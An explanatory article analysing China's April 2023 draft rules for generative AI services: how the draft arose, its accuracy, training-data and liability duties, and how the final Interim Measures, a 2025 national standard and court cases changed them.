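# China's April 2023 draft rules for generative AI and the public comment period

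## What the draft was and why the regulator wrote it

The Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (Draft for Comment), or the Draft Measures, were a proposed Chinese regulation for software that generates text, images, audio, video or code. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, published them on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translated all 21 articles into English in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under the draft, a company would have needed a security assessment before opening a chatbot to the public. It would then have been responsible for everything the chatbot wrote, which had to be "true and accurate". A binding, less restrictive version, the Interim Measures, followed in July and took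 effect on 15 August 2023.

### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The CAC is both a state agency and a Communist Party office, and it grew out of the propaganda system. In May 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, set up a State Internet Information Office to unify the policing of websites. In August 2014 it gave the reorganised office, now called the CAC in English, authority over online content. A restructuring in 2018 placed the CAC among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) explains that, under its Party name, the CAC is the general office of a cyberspace commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Three laws passed between 2016 and 2021 extended its powers to cybersecurity, data security and personal information. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion.

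The Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) probably wrote the Draft Measures. The main evidence is the postal address in the CAC's notice of 11 April, which asked people to send letters to that bureau (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023). *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* treats the bureau that receives comments as the probable drafter (Sheehan, 2024). By the same reasoning, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law probably wrote the CAC's two earlier sets of rules on algorithms and AI. The difference could matter because each bureau chief tends to consult a separate circle of experts. But the CAC does not publish its organisational structure, so outsiders have little way to check the inference.

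"Measures" rank fairly low in Chinese law. Laws passed by the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its standing committee rank highest, followed by the State Council's administrative regulations and then the departmental rules that individual agencies issue. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) describes its own rules as departmental rules, which are binding under China's Legislation Law. DigiChina questions that status because the CAC is not formally a State Council department, and the Personal Information Protection Law refers to "CAC provisions" where the usual wording would be "departmental rules". The final text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), kept the same form and appeared as an order signed by seven agency heads.

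The penalties reflect the draft's low rank. Article 20 referred violations to the three existing laws. Where those had no suitable provision, regulators could fine a provider between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, at most about US$14,500 at the time. The same article let regulators suspend or terminate the service, which was a more serious threat than the fine to a company the size of Baidu.

### From ChatGPT to the draft

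OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within days, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong. On 3 February 2023, a Hangzhou company launched a Chinese chatbot called ChatYuan that lasted six days, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023).

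Later that month, reports emerged that regulators had told large platforms to keep ChatGPT off their services. Georgetown Security Studies Review dates the instruction to 22 February and names Alibaba and Tencent as the recipients. ThePrint, relaying a Nikkei Asia report, names Tencent and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and no Chinese authority is known to have published such a ban. Regulators also reportedly wanted companies to notify them before launching anything like ChatGPT. This second instruction looks like an early form of the draft's approval requirements. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (Kawashima, 2025), a Japanese study of how China balances AI regulation against innovation, suggests that the final regulation incorporated it.

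Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its Ernie Bot on 16 March. Its founder, Robin Li, spoke for half an hour with slides and pre-recorded video, and only selected users got access (Feng and Pan, 2023, *Baidu unveils China’s answer to ChatGPT with no live preview*). On 10 April the AI company SenseTime showed its own chatbot, SenseNova. The next day Alibaba announced that it would put its model, Tongyi Qianwen, into smart speakers and office software, and the CAC published the Draft Measures. That same week, the state-run Economic Daily warned of a "valuation bubble" in technology shares, given that no company yet had a commercial product (Gordon, 2023, *Beijing state media warns against ‘excessive hype’ around A.I*). Because the market had barely opened, the CAC could set conditions before the services were widely used.

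Journalists who tried the invitation-only Ernie Bot found that it wrote good Chinese, made factual errors and avoided political questions, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*. The errors follow from how a language model works. During pre-training, it learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. A false sentence can fit the learned patterns as well as a true one, so the model can state falsehoods fluently, which engineers call hallucination.

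Developers then adjust the model's behaviour with further training, which the Draft Measures call optimization training. For instance, they may have people rank alternative answers. This helps, but at ChatGPT's launch OpenAI acknowledged that the model gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and explained that this part of the training had no source of truth.

### Why new rules after three months

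China already had rules for machine-generated text. Regulators signed the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, audio, video and "virtual scenes". They ban fake news, require labels on synthetic content and oblige providers to register users under their real names. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, then also on OpenAI's board, discussed them in *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a DigiChina forum of specialists on the draft. She called them a solid initial foundation for regulating chatbots and found it interesting to see new provisions so soon.

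The CAC's earlier regulation of algorithms partly explains why it wrote the draft. Its first major set of rules, on recommendation algorithms, grew out of a dispute over the news app Toutiao. In December 2016 the founder of its parent company, ByteDance, told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, responded within the month that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms. In April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They require platforms to manually intervene in lists of trending topics and give users the right to switch recommendations off. They also created the algorithm filing, a registration of an algorithm's basic details with the CAC.

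Chinese officials started work on what became the deep synthesis rules after a face-swapped television clip went viral in February 2019. An internet user had replaced one actress's face with another's, and the officials' initial concern was deepfakes. The following year, the research institute of Tencent, which had large commercial plans for generated media, proposed "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term for a broader concept. Regulators adopted the term and a broad definition that included text. Sheehan leaves open whether the company's report led the CAC to broaden the rules or the CAC had planned to do so anyway.

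To explain the puzzle, Matt Sheehan points out in the DigiChina forum that although the deep synthesis rules covered text, officials had written them with faked pictures and voices in mind, before tens of millions of people were using chatbots. A demand for "true and accurate" output makes sense for a system that answers questions but little sense for one that draws pictures. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) similarly argues that labels are a better remedy for a fake video than for a wrong answer. He also notes that the older rules applied only to services provided through the internet. That gap cannot have mattered much in April 2023, since the chatbots causing the excitement ran online.

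Sheehan also explains that the CAC could move so quickly because it can reuse tools from its earlier rules, even though it regulates one application at a time and has to write new rules whenever the technology shifts. The Draft Measures reused the algorithm filing and a security assessment that the CAC had created in 2018 for online services that can influence public opinion.

Rogier Creemers of Leiden University was less surprised by the draft. Creemers argued in the same forum that the CAC had issued very similar regulations for every kind of online content since 2014. Each listed forbidden content, made the large service providers liable and set security requirements. A comparison of the texts largely supports this. Kawashima matches much of the draft's list of prohibited content, item by item, to rules on online content that the CAC adopted in December 2019. Both prohibit subversion,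 separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and disturbance of social order.

The articles on training follow the earlier rules less closely. As Toner pointed out, the deep synthesis rules touched only briefly on training data, while the Draft Measures imposed broad and demanding requirements on it. Creemers's account therefore explains most of what the CAC forbade, and Sheehan's explains why the CAC returned to the subject in the spring of 2023 and regulated more of how models are made.

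Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies gave a technical reason for that reach. Chinese censorship had long relied on finding forbidden words in searches and messages. Triolo argued that keywords would not work against a system that composes a new answer to every question, so regulators would have to push companies to build political conformity into the models themselves. He overstated the problem when he suggested that nobody could monitor or block the output. A company can screen answers before users see them, and Article 15 of the draft assumed that companies would filter. But a keyword filter can miss a forbidden idea in unfamiliar wording, which gave the CAC a reason to regulate training as well.

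Sheehan and Triolo both thought the CAC had rushed the draft. *Public views sought on new AI draft rules* (Cao, 2023), a state newspaper report, quotes the law scholar Zheng Ning describing it as a quick response to a new industry. Kawashima disputes that officials threw it together after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and points to the articles on pre-training, optimization training and human annotation as signs of careful study. The dates are consistent with both views. After the Party's Central Committee called for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in December 2020, the CAC took almost nine months to publish the first draft, on algorithms, and almost fourteen to publish the second, on deepfakes. It published the Draft Measures 132 days after ChatGPT's release, which is fast for the CAC but long enough for work to have begun well before GPT-4.

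Officials gave more general reasons in a question-and-answer sheet on the final text, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*: the spread of false information, violations of personal information rights, data security, and bias and discrimination.

### The 21 articles

Most of the duties fell on the "provider", meaning any organisation or individual that used generative AI to offer a generation service to others, including through an API (a programming interface that lets one company's software use another company's model). The table groups the articles by the stage at which they applied.

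| Stage | Articles | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim and scope | 1–3, 21 | Parent laws; services to the public in mainland China; state support for AI; start date left blank |
| Training | 4(2), 7, 8 | Prevent discrimination in design and data selection; use lawful, accurate and diverse data; set rules for the people who annotate data, train them and spot-check their work |
| Before launch | 6 | Submit a security assessment to the CAC and complete the algorithm filing |
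| During service | 4, 5, 9–12, 14, 16–18 | Keep output true, accurate and free of prohibited content; bear a producer's responsibility for it; protect users' data; label output; disclose details of data and algorithms when regulators require it; keep the service stable |
| After a fault | 13, 15, 19 | Handle complaints; stop harmful output; filter it and retrain the model within three months; cut off users who break the law |
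| Penalties | 20 | Sanctions under existing laws; otherwise warnings, orders to correct, suspension and fines |

Unlike the other articles, Article 3 offers the industry support. It backs "indigenous innovation" and encourages the use of "secure and reliable" software and data. Kawashima recognises these phrases from Chinese industrial and procurement policy, where they usually signal a preference for domestic products. Kawashima nevertheless concludes that control of public opinion shaped the draft more than industrial policy did, because domestic companies faced the same strict duties as foreign ones.

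Several smaller duties concerned the provider's dealings with users:

- Real names (Article 9): providers had to ask users for their real identities, as the Cybersecurity Law already required of network operators.
- Over-reliance (Article 10): providers had to state whom and what the service was for, and take steps against excessive reliance or addiction.
- Profiling (Article 11): providers could not build profiles of users from their prompts and usage records, or pass the prompts on to others, unless another law provided otherwise.
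- Labelling (Article 16): providers had to mark generated images, video and other content as the deep synthesis rules prescribed.
- Complaints (Article 13): providers had to set up a complaints channel and act promptly on requests to correct, delete or mask personal information. In the DigiChina forum, Caroline Meinhardt doubted that companies could commit to making such changes in their training data.

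## True and accurate output, clean training data and the three-month deadline

The most disputed clauses of the Draft Measures concerned what a model could generate and what data it could be trained on. They contained four duties, which are easy to mistake for a single demand for truth. The key words below come from DigiChina's translation.

| Duty | Article | Key words | Applied to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
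| Accuracy | 4(4) | "shall be true and accurate" | All output |
| Values and prohibited content | 4(1) | "shall reflect the Socialist Core Values"; "may not contain" the listed content | All output |
| Training data | 7 | lawful sources; no "content infringing intellectual property rights"; "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Data for pre-training and optimization training |
| Correction | 15 | "through such methods as optimization training within three months" | Faulty output that the provider found or users reported |

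The draft required only training data to be objective and diverse. No article obliged a chatbot to give balanced answers or set out several views, so a one-sided answer could comply if it was true and contained nothing prohibited. A false answer could breach two parts of Article 4, because the article required output to be true and accurate and Article 4(1) also listed "false information" as prohibited content, alongside terrorism and pornography.

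### Accuracy: result or conduct

Article 4(4) of the draft combined two kinds of duty in one sentence. The words "shall be true and accurate" required providers to achieve a result. The rest of the sentence, which called for measures "to prevent the generation of false information", was closer to a duty to act competently, which a provider can meet even if the outcome is bad. But a provider whose chatbot had stated a falsehood would already have breached the first half, so good safeguards under the second half would have been no defence.

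Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and 1% of them contain an error. Under a duty of result, the provider commits 100,000 breaches a day, and cutting the error rate to 0.1% would still leave 10,000. Under a duty of conduct, a regulator would ask only whether the provider had adequate safeguards in testing the model, warning users and fixing known faults. The error rate would still be evidence, since a rate of 1% would suggest poor safeguards if competitors all managed 0.1%.

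Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected in its forum that models learn patterns in text but not which of them are true. He expected the clause to discourage companies from launching products and to make them spend more than Western rivals on checking data and answers. Chinese commercial lawyers agreed with him about the technology. *要点解析* (2023), a bilingual commentary by the law firm Zhong Lun, called accuracy "practically impossible" to ensure and pointed out that the draft never defined false information. Duan, Cai and Zou (2023), of the firm Han Kun, wrote that hallucination seemed unavoidable. In October 2026, Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* still described hallucination as difficult to eliminate.

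Chen is right that a language model has no grasp of truth, but that does not rule out a law demanding accuracy. Publishers are liable for libel even though a printing press has no grasp of truth either. The main difficulty is volume, because nobody can read 10 million answers a day the way a publisher can read a book before printing it.

There is still a reasonable case for the draft. Chen Zhi, a researcher at a Chinese science-policy academy, argued in China Daily's *Experts' take on AI service management* (2023) that these systems quickly produce large amounts of misleading material that people cannot recognise as false, and that they had spread too fast for governments and the public to prepare. The provider is better placed than any user to reduce errors across the whole service. A duty of result is also easy to enforce, since an official needs only the wrong answer and no knowledge of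 the model. And 100,000 breaches would not have meant 100,000 fines, because the draft's penalties began with warnings and orders to correct, and kept fines and suspension for providers that refused or for grave cases. But the draft would still have left every provider permanently in breach and let the CAC choose which ones to pursue.

The clause also fits fiction and images badly. Nearly every sentence of a ghost story is false, and the draft had no exception for fiction. A sensible official would have applied Article 4(4) only to what readers take as statements of fact, but the draft did not state that limit. Sheehan saw the problem with images at once. A drawing of a dragon, for example, cannot be accurate. A realistic picture of a flood that never happened can deceive people, but the labels required by Article 16 deal with that more directly.

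Falsehoods that the user asked for are a harder case. A teacher might want a fake news story for pupils to take apart, and a swindler might want the same story to publish. The output is identical, and under a duty of result the provider breaches it both times. If a user asks for a summary of a dishonest press release, a faithful summary also repeats the lies. Zhong Lun noted that Article 4 placed these content duties on providers and none on users. The firm doubted that providers could review everything, and worried that doing so would expose business customers' confidential information.

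The draft named no authority to settle disputed facts, such as the death toll of a battle on which historians disagree. A 2025 national standard offers a criterion, which *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, renders as "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". That criterion rules out the claim that the earth is flat, but it is less help with a live controversy, where a minority view that later proved right would count as an error. Chen also raised the problem of incomplete answers. An answer may give the right dose of a medicine but leave out a dangerous interaction, and he could not tell from the draft whether completeness was part of truth.

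The final text no longer requires providers to ensure that output is true and accurate. Article 4(5) of the Interim Measures instead tells them to take "effective measures" (采取有效措施), suited to the type of service, to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable. The word for "true" (真实) no longer applies to output. Because the measures depend on the type of service, officials have a basis for treating a story generator differently from a medical adviser. Legal scholars Sun and Zeng, who compare the two versions in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe a general shift from outcome-based to conduct-based duties.

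A court has since read the clause the same way. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the claim and generated a promise of 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the company for 9,999 yuan. According to Song and Wu's newspaper report *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim because the company was not at fault and Liang had not proved any loss. The company had displayed prominent warnings and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and gives them to the model before it answers. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the court held that Article 4(5) does not guarantee error-free answers, and that checking the accuracy of all output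 was beyond current technology. The ruling concerns compensation between private parties, so it is only indirect evidence of how the CAC would enforce the clause.

### Values and prohibited content

Article 4(1) required generated content to reflect the Socialist Core Values and banned certain kinds of content. The values are an official list of twelve ideals, including prosperity, democracy and patriotism. Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations called the term "nebulous" in the DigiChina forum. Much of what a model produces, such as a spreadsheet formula or a soup recipe, doesn't reflect any values, so the requirement has no clear meaning there, and the ban was the part that officials could apply.

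Article 4(1)'s list of prohibited content ended with anything that "may upset economic order or social order", which could include true statements. An accurate answer about a bank's losses, for example, might start a run on the bank. The draft had no rule for resolving conflicts between this ban and Article 4(4)'s requirement that output be true and accurate. A provider's safest course was to have the model decline such questions, as Ernie Bot already did with political ones, because a refusal contains nothing false or prohibited.

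Huang expected companies to comply either by training on text that had already passed through Chinese censorship or by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which optimizes a model using people's ratings of its answers. Triolo, who had argued that keyword censorship would not carry over to chatbots, added that heavy guardrails could make the answers too predictable to interest anyone. He was partly right about keywords. The 2025 standard still recommends a bank of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, but it also recommends classification models, which sort text by learned categories and can catch a prohibited idea in new wording.

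The best argument for the ban, from the CAC's side, was consistency with existing law, which already barred websites from publishing this material. A chatbot without the same limits would have been an easy way around them. Whatever one thinks of the censorship, the CAC would have found it hard to defend a separate standard for chatbots.

The ban remained a duty of result in July. Article 4(1) of the Interim Measures requires providers and users to "uphold" (坚持) the core values, where the draft had "reflect" (体现), and forbids them to generate the listed content. The final list is longer in places and adds, for example, damage to the national image. It drops the catch-all about economic and social order but adds harm to "social stability". "False information" became "false and harmful information" (虚假有害信息), within a list of content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, so a harmless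 mistake about a campus is no longer in the same category as incitement.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, made the same distinction in a comment printed with the report on the Hangzhou case. He reads the judgment as imposing a duty of result for illegal content and a duty of conduct for accuracy. However, the court reportedly described the duty for illegal content as a strict duty of review, which might allow a provider to argue that it had reviewed properly.

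### Clean training data

Article 7 made providers responsible for the legality of their data sources. The data could not contain infringing material, and providers needed the consent of the people concerned, or some other legal basis, to use personal information. Providers also had to be "able to ensure" (能够保证) the four qualities in the table, so this was also a duty of result.

Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, took this to mean fact-checking all the training data, "a herculean task". For example, Baidu said in 2021 that the data for its ERNIE 3.0 model included encyclopedias, web pages, discussion forums, and poetry and couplets. Someone could in principle check the encyclopedias, but it is unclear what veracity would mean for a couplet.

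Helen Toner argued in the DigiChina forum that the amount of available data already limited the size and sophistication of the best models, and that strict, vague rules would most likely leave Chinese developers struggling to assemble datasets as large as their competitors'. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) reported a related worry among practitioners in China, that developers rely on open-web text and synthetic data (text written by other models), and nobody can vouch for the truth of either. Companies that built on open-source models had even more difficulty, because the makers of those models often do not disclose all their training data and several contributors may have modified a model in turn.

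The requirements also conflicted with one another. Duan and colleagues noted that developers usually scrape their data from the internet and inevitably take in copyrighted works, and that lawyers everywhere disagree about whether training on such works is infringement. Some argue that excluding them would reduce the quality and diversity of the data, which Article 7 also protected. Read literally, Article 7's accuracy requirement would even have barred a standard method of making models more accurate during optimization training. In this method, people rank two answers so that a model learns to prefer the true one, which means the false one is part of the training data.

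Toner herself gave the best argument on the other side. The rule might have forced Chinese teams to build much better filtering tools, which could have become an advantage. Errors in the data do show up in answers, and removing a bad source once takes less work than correcting its effects one answer at a time. This supports a duty to clean the data, but not a duty to guarantee that it is clean.

The final Article 7 is close to that position. Providers must take "effective measures" to raise the quality of training data and to enhance (增强) its veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, whereas the draft required them to guarantee those four qualities. On intellectual property, the draft described what the data must not contain. The final text instead forbids providers to infringe others' lawful rights, which leaves the question of whether training does so to copyright law. It also adds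 a requirement that foundation models, as well as data, come from lawful sources.

### Three months to stop a repetition

Article 15 applied when a provider found, or a user reported, output that broke any requirement of the draft. The provider had to filter the content and take similar measures. It then had three months to prevent the model from generating the content again, "through such methods as optimization training". The Chinese wording (通过模型优化训练等方式) also presents this training as one method among others. The article did not require providers to train a new model from scratch, which would have been far more expensive. The wording may have caused some confusion because, as Sun and Zeng remark, "optimization" in machine learning usually refers to a step in any training process. Engineers call the later adjustment fine-tuning.

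A company can install a filter within hours, but the filter leaves the model unchanged. It misses new wordings and may block harmless answers, and it can't detect a new factual error unless it has something reliable to compare the answer with. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and the change often carries over to wordings that were not in the training examples. It makes a bad answer less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it can damage other behaviour. Testers can't prove that a fault is gone, because they can try only a tiny share of the questions users might ask.

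Some faults are easy to repair. In May 2026 a diner in Zhenjiang asked an AI app to book a table. The app confirmed the booking, but the diner found on arrival that the restaurant took no bookings through it. By late June the same app was replying that it could not book directly, according to the Legal Daily's *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导* (2026). The company may have retrained the model or added an instruction, and either would have satisfied Article 15. A tendency to invent facts is harder to repair. Tao Qian, a law professor, told the newspaper that data cleaning, tuning, keyword lists, external guardrails and retrieval can reduce hallucination, but that AI still cannot guarantee true, accurate and complete content.

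The burden therefore depended on what counted as generating the content "again". A filter would nearly have been enough if it meant the same false sentence, but if it meant the same kind of mistake, no company could have complied, even in three years. Duan and colleagues thought the article hard to carry out because engineers struggle to trace a violation to its source in a model and to retrain the model to prevent it. The accuracy duty added to the burden because every reported error started a new three-month period. In the invented example, if users reported one error in a thousand, the provider would receive 100 reports a day, or about 9,000 in three months. It could have handled them in batches, retraining every month or two, but could not have promised that each correction would last.

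Zhang read the deadline more favourably, as a grace period. She suggested that officials knew the technology was hard to control, and that allowing three months for repairs let them avoid shutting down too many products. This is a plausible forecast of how the CAC would have behaved, but the draft's text offers less support for it. Article 13 required providers to stop generating non-conforming content once they knew of it, and no article suspended penalties during the three months, so companies would have been relying on the CAC's patience. Even so, a fixed period is easier to plan for than a demand for immediate repair, and the lawyers complained much more about the promised result than about the time allowed.

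The final text drops the three-month deadline but keeps the training duty. Sun and Zeng's comparison describes the new Article 14 as only requiring providers to stop, remove and report illegal content, but the Chinese text also requires them to make corrections through "measures such as model optimization training" (采取模型优化训练等措施进行整改). An English version on CYRILLA, an online collection of digital-rights law, includes the same requirement.

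The draft's duty covered any output that broke its rules, including an innocent factual error. Article 14 of the final version covers only "illegal content" (违法内容), which it does not define. Sun and Zeng take this to be the content that Article 4(1) prohibits. The final version is in some ways stricter about that content, because the provider must act "promptly" and report the matter to the authorities.

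### From legal duties to pass rates

Neither version specified how good a model had to be. A national standard in force since 1 November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, does. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction states that it supports the filing of services with regulators, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to meet it. The standard lists 31 risks, from subversion to breach of privacy, and sets these thresholds:

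| Test | Sample | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each source of training data | Random sample | Reject the source if over 5% is illegal or harmful |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items per medium | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | At least 10% of items per medium | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all the risks |
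| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last row is relevant to Triolo's fear of dull, evasive chatbots. A model should answer some questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can no longer avoid risk by having its model refuse everything sensitive. "Diversity" of data now means only having several sources for each language and each medium.

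There is no pass rate for general accuracy. Providers must take technical measures to reduce errors, and an assessor checks that the company's technical plan includes some. Serious inaccuracy is among the 31 risks, but only for sensitive uses such as medical or financial information. When monitoring reveals a safety problem, the provider must deal with it promptly and improve the model through targeted fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, again with no fixed deadline.

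The standard's 90% pass rate allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, even though prohibited content is banned outright. This is partly because the standard defines model output as raw text before filtering, and the test questions concentrate on the risks. Training has to bring the model to 90%, and filters are meant to catch much of the rest. A prohibited answer that reaches a user still breaches Article 4(1), whatever the model's test score. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

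## Who was covered, who was liable and what had to be approved first

Article 2 of the Draft Measures defined in one sentence who had to meet the duties on output and training data. A widely circulated English translation of that sentence is probably wrong.

### Research, internal use and "the public"

In DigiChina's translation, the draft applies to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and, separately, "to the provision of services to the public". On that wording, a laboratory that never released anything would have had to follow the rules. Helen Toner, one of the four translators, called it ambitious and unusual in the DigiChina forum to hold researchers to such standards, and noted that the remaining articles addressed only providers of products and services.

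Sun and Zeng explain the oddity in a footnote, calling the translation misleading. On their reading, serving the public is an additional condition, so the draft covered development or use only where someone offered a service to the public in mainland China. The Chinese grammar supports this reading. The sentence (研发、利用生成式人工智能产品,面向中华人民共和国境内公众提供服务的,适用本办法) puts developing or using a product first, then providing services to the public, and a single particle, 的, ends the whole phrase. That particle marks the condition for a rule to apply. The sentence has no "or" between the two parts, whereas Article 20 uses "or" (或者) to separate alternative conditions.

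Chinese commercial lawyers read the sentence the same way at the time. Duan, Cai and Zou (2023), in *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, translated it as developing and using products "to provide services to the public". Zhong Lun thought internal use, scientific research and use in manufacturing seemed to fall outside its scope.

The translation affects how far the CAC appears to have retreated in July. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, write that the draft was not restricted to public-facing services and that the CAC narrowed it after the consultation,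 which would be a large retreat. If Sun and Zeng are right, as the Chinese text suggests, the draft already contained this limit and the CAC mostly made it explicit.

The draft never defined "the public", so spelling out the exemption in the final text still helped. Sun and Zeng asked whether the term covered a service licensed to one company for in-house use, or one open only to certain institutions. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling, could not tell whether it meant only consumers, which would have excluded services for businesses. Clifford Chance's *China moves to further regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) advised that supplying selected companies or a few pre-identified trial users should not necessarily trigger the rules. Han Kun's lawyers said in *平衡与发展* (2023), a commentary on the final text, that the exemption eased the worries of companies that wanted to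 use generative AI internally.

The Interim Measures don't define "the public" either. Sun and Zeng point to an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported internal use and the supply of the technology from one exempt organisation to another. The exemption doesn't extend to the deep synthesis rules or the rules on recommendation algorithms, which apply whether a service's customers are individuals, businesses or the public. A company that trains a model in private and later launches it must answer for the training data under Article 7.

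### Responsibility as the producer

Under Article 5, a provider bore "responsibility as the producer of the content generated by the product". The article expressly included companies that let others generate content through an API. If one company sold API access to its model and another used it to build a tutoring app, both would have been responsible as producers of any prohibited content in the app's answers. The draft had no rule for dividing the responsibility between them.

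Toner called this approach "appealingly simple" and noted that the same problem had puzzled European Union policymakers for months. But she objected that the developer would be liable for everything, including its customer's choices about how to design the app and restrict its users. For instance, the tutoring company might instruct the model never to refuse a question. The developer would still be liable for the result, even though it did not choose that instruction and may never have looked at it. Duan and colleagues similarly thought it debatable whether the provider should be responsible every time users find ways to extract harmful content from a service.

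There is a good case for making one party always responsible. In The China Project's *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum* (2023), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium described a core principle of Chinese internet regulation: ideally, all online content should have a responsible party. She was discussing labels and traceability, but Article 5 fits the principle. Regulators can also supervise a few dozen developers more easily than thousands of apps. The developer can retrain the model, set conditions for its customers and cut off those who break them. Someone defamed by a chatbot would not need to find out which company caused the fault.

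However, these reasons support making the developer answerable, while the draft made every provider in the chain answerable. Sun and Zeng expected companies to divide the risk by contract, with app makers trying to pass it up to developers. They warned that the outcome would depend on each side's resources and on who knew more about the system. For example, a small tutoring company would probably be unable to make a company the size of Baidu accept the risk.

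The draft's Article 11 banned providers from passing users' prompts to others, which also made things difficult for apps that rely on an API. A tutoring app, for example, has to send each question to the model's developer to get an answer, so on a literal reading it could have operated only if another law or regulation allowed the sharing. The final version of Article 11 forbids only illegal sharing.

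The draft's term for the liable party, "generated content producer" (生成内容生产者), was new, and Sun and Zeng point out that no law defined it. "Producer" could have implied either a publisher's responsibility for its articles or a manufacturer's responsibility for its goods. Article 9 of the Interim Measures instead uses "producer of online information content" (网络信息内容生产者). This term comes from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content, which set out the duties of producers and distinguish those who create, reproduce or publish content from the platforms that carry it and from ordinary users.

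The new term still fits awkwardly because, unlike a newspaper, a chatbot writes about subjects its users choose. Article 9 also adds the Cybersecurity Law's information security duties. Sun and Zeng suspect the exact scope of the responsibility will become clear only when the CAC investigates a provider.

Toner had wondered whether the API clause would survive the consultation. It did, in Article 22's definition of a provider, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces in English. But the final Article 2 defines a generative AI service as one for the mainland public, and the text leaves unclear whether a developer that sells API access only to businesses offers one. The developer could argue that it does not, while regulators could reply that the tutoring app's pupils are members of the public and that the developer's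 model writes their answers.

Article 9 also requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users. Zhong Lun's *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations* (2023) suggests that providers can use these agreements to transfer compliance risks to users. Sun and Zeng reply that providers cannot shift all of their liability, because the same article makes them responsible as producers. An agreement can determine which party bears a loss, but a regulator can still pursue the provider.

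Article 19 of the draft required providers to suspend or terminate service to users they found breaking the law or violating business ethics or social morality. The examples included spam, malicious comments and malware. This could have punished the wrong people where a developer supplied its model through an API. If the developer's direct customer was a tutoring company, suspending that company over one pupil's spam would have cut off every pupil. Article 14 of the final text covers only illegal activities and also allows providers to issue warnings or restrict functions, but it requires them to keep records and report the user's conduct to the authorities.

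### Assessment and filing before launch

Article 6 required a provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC and complete the algorithm filing before offering any service to the public. Both procedures already existed, but Zhong Lun's description of them shows that the draft would have tightened them:

| Procedure | Existing rules | Draft Article 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security assessment | The company assesses itself or hires an assessor, then sends the report to city-level or higher internet and police authorities before launch | Submission to the national CAC before launch |
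| Algorithm filing | Within ten working days of starting the service | Before launch |

The larger change was that more services would have to go through them. The existing assessment rules apply to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", meaning services that let people voice opinions publicly or that can move people to act together. Duan and colleagues write that the draft would have deemed all generative AI products to have these features. An app that turned selfies into cartoons would therefore have needed the same assessment as a general chatbot. Sun and Zeng report that a group of seven Chinese scholars proposed assessing only the services that actually had these features.

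The CAC had some reason for its presumption, since a general chatbot that writes recipes can also write political leaflets, however the company describes it. That reasoning is much weaker for a tool that only turns selfies into cartoons.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures drops the presumption and applies only to services that have the two properties. In the official Chinese text, providers must "carry out" (开展) an assessment under the relevant state rules, whereas the draft required them to "submit" (申报) one to the CAC. The article also omits the draft's requirement to do this before launch, although the existing assessment rules already require it.

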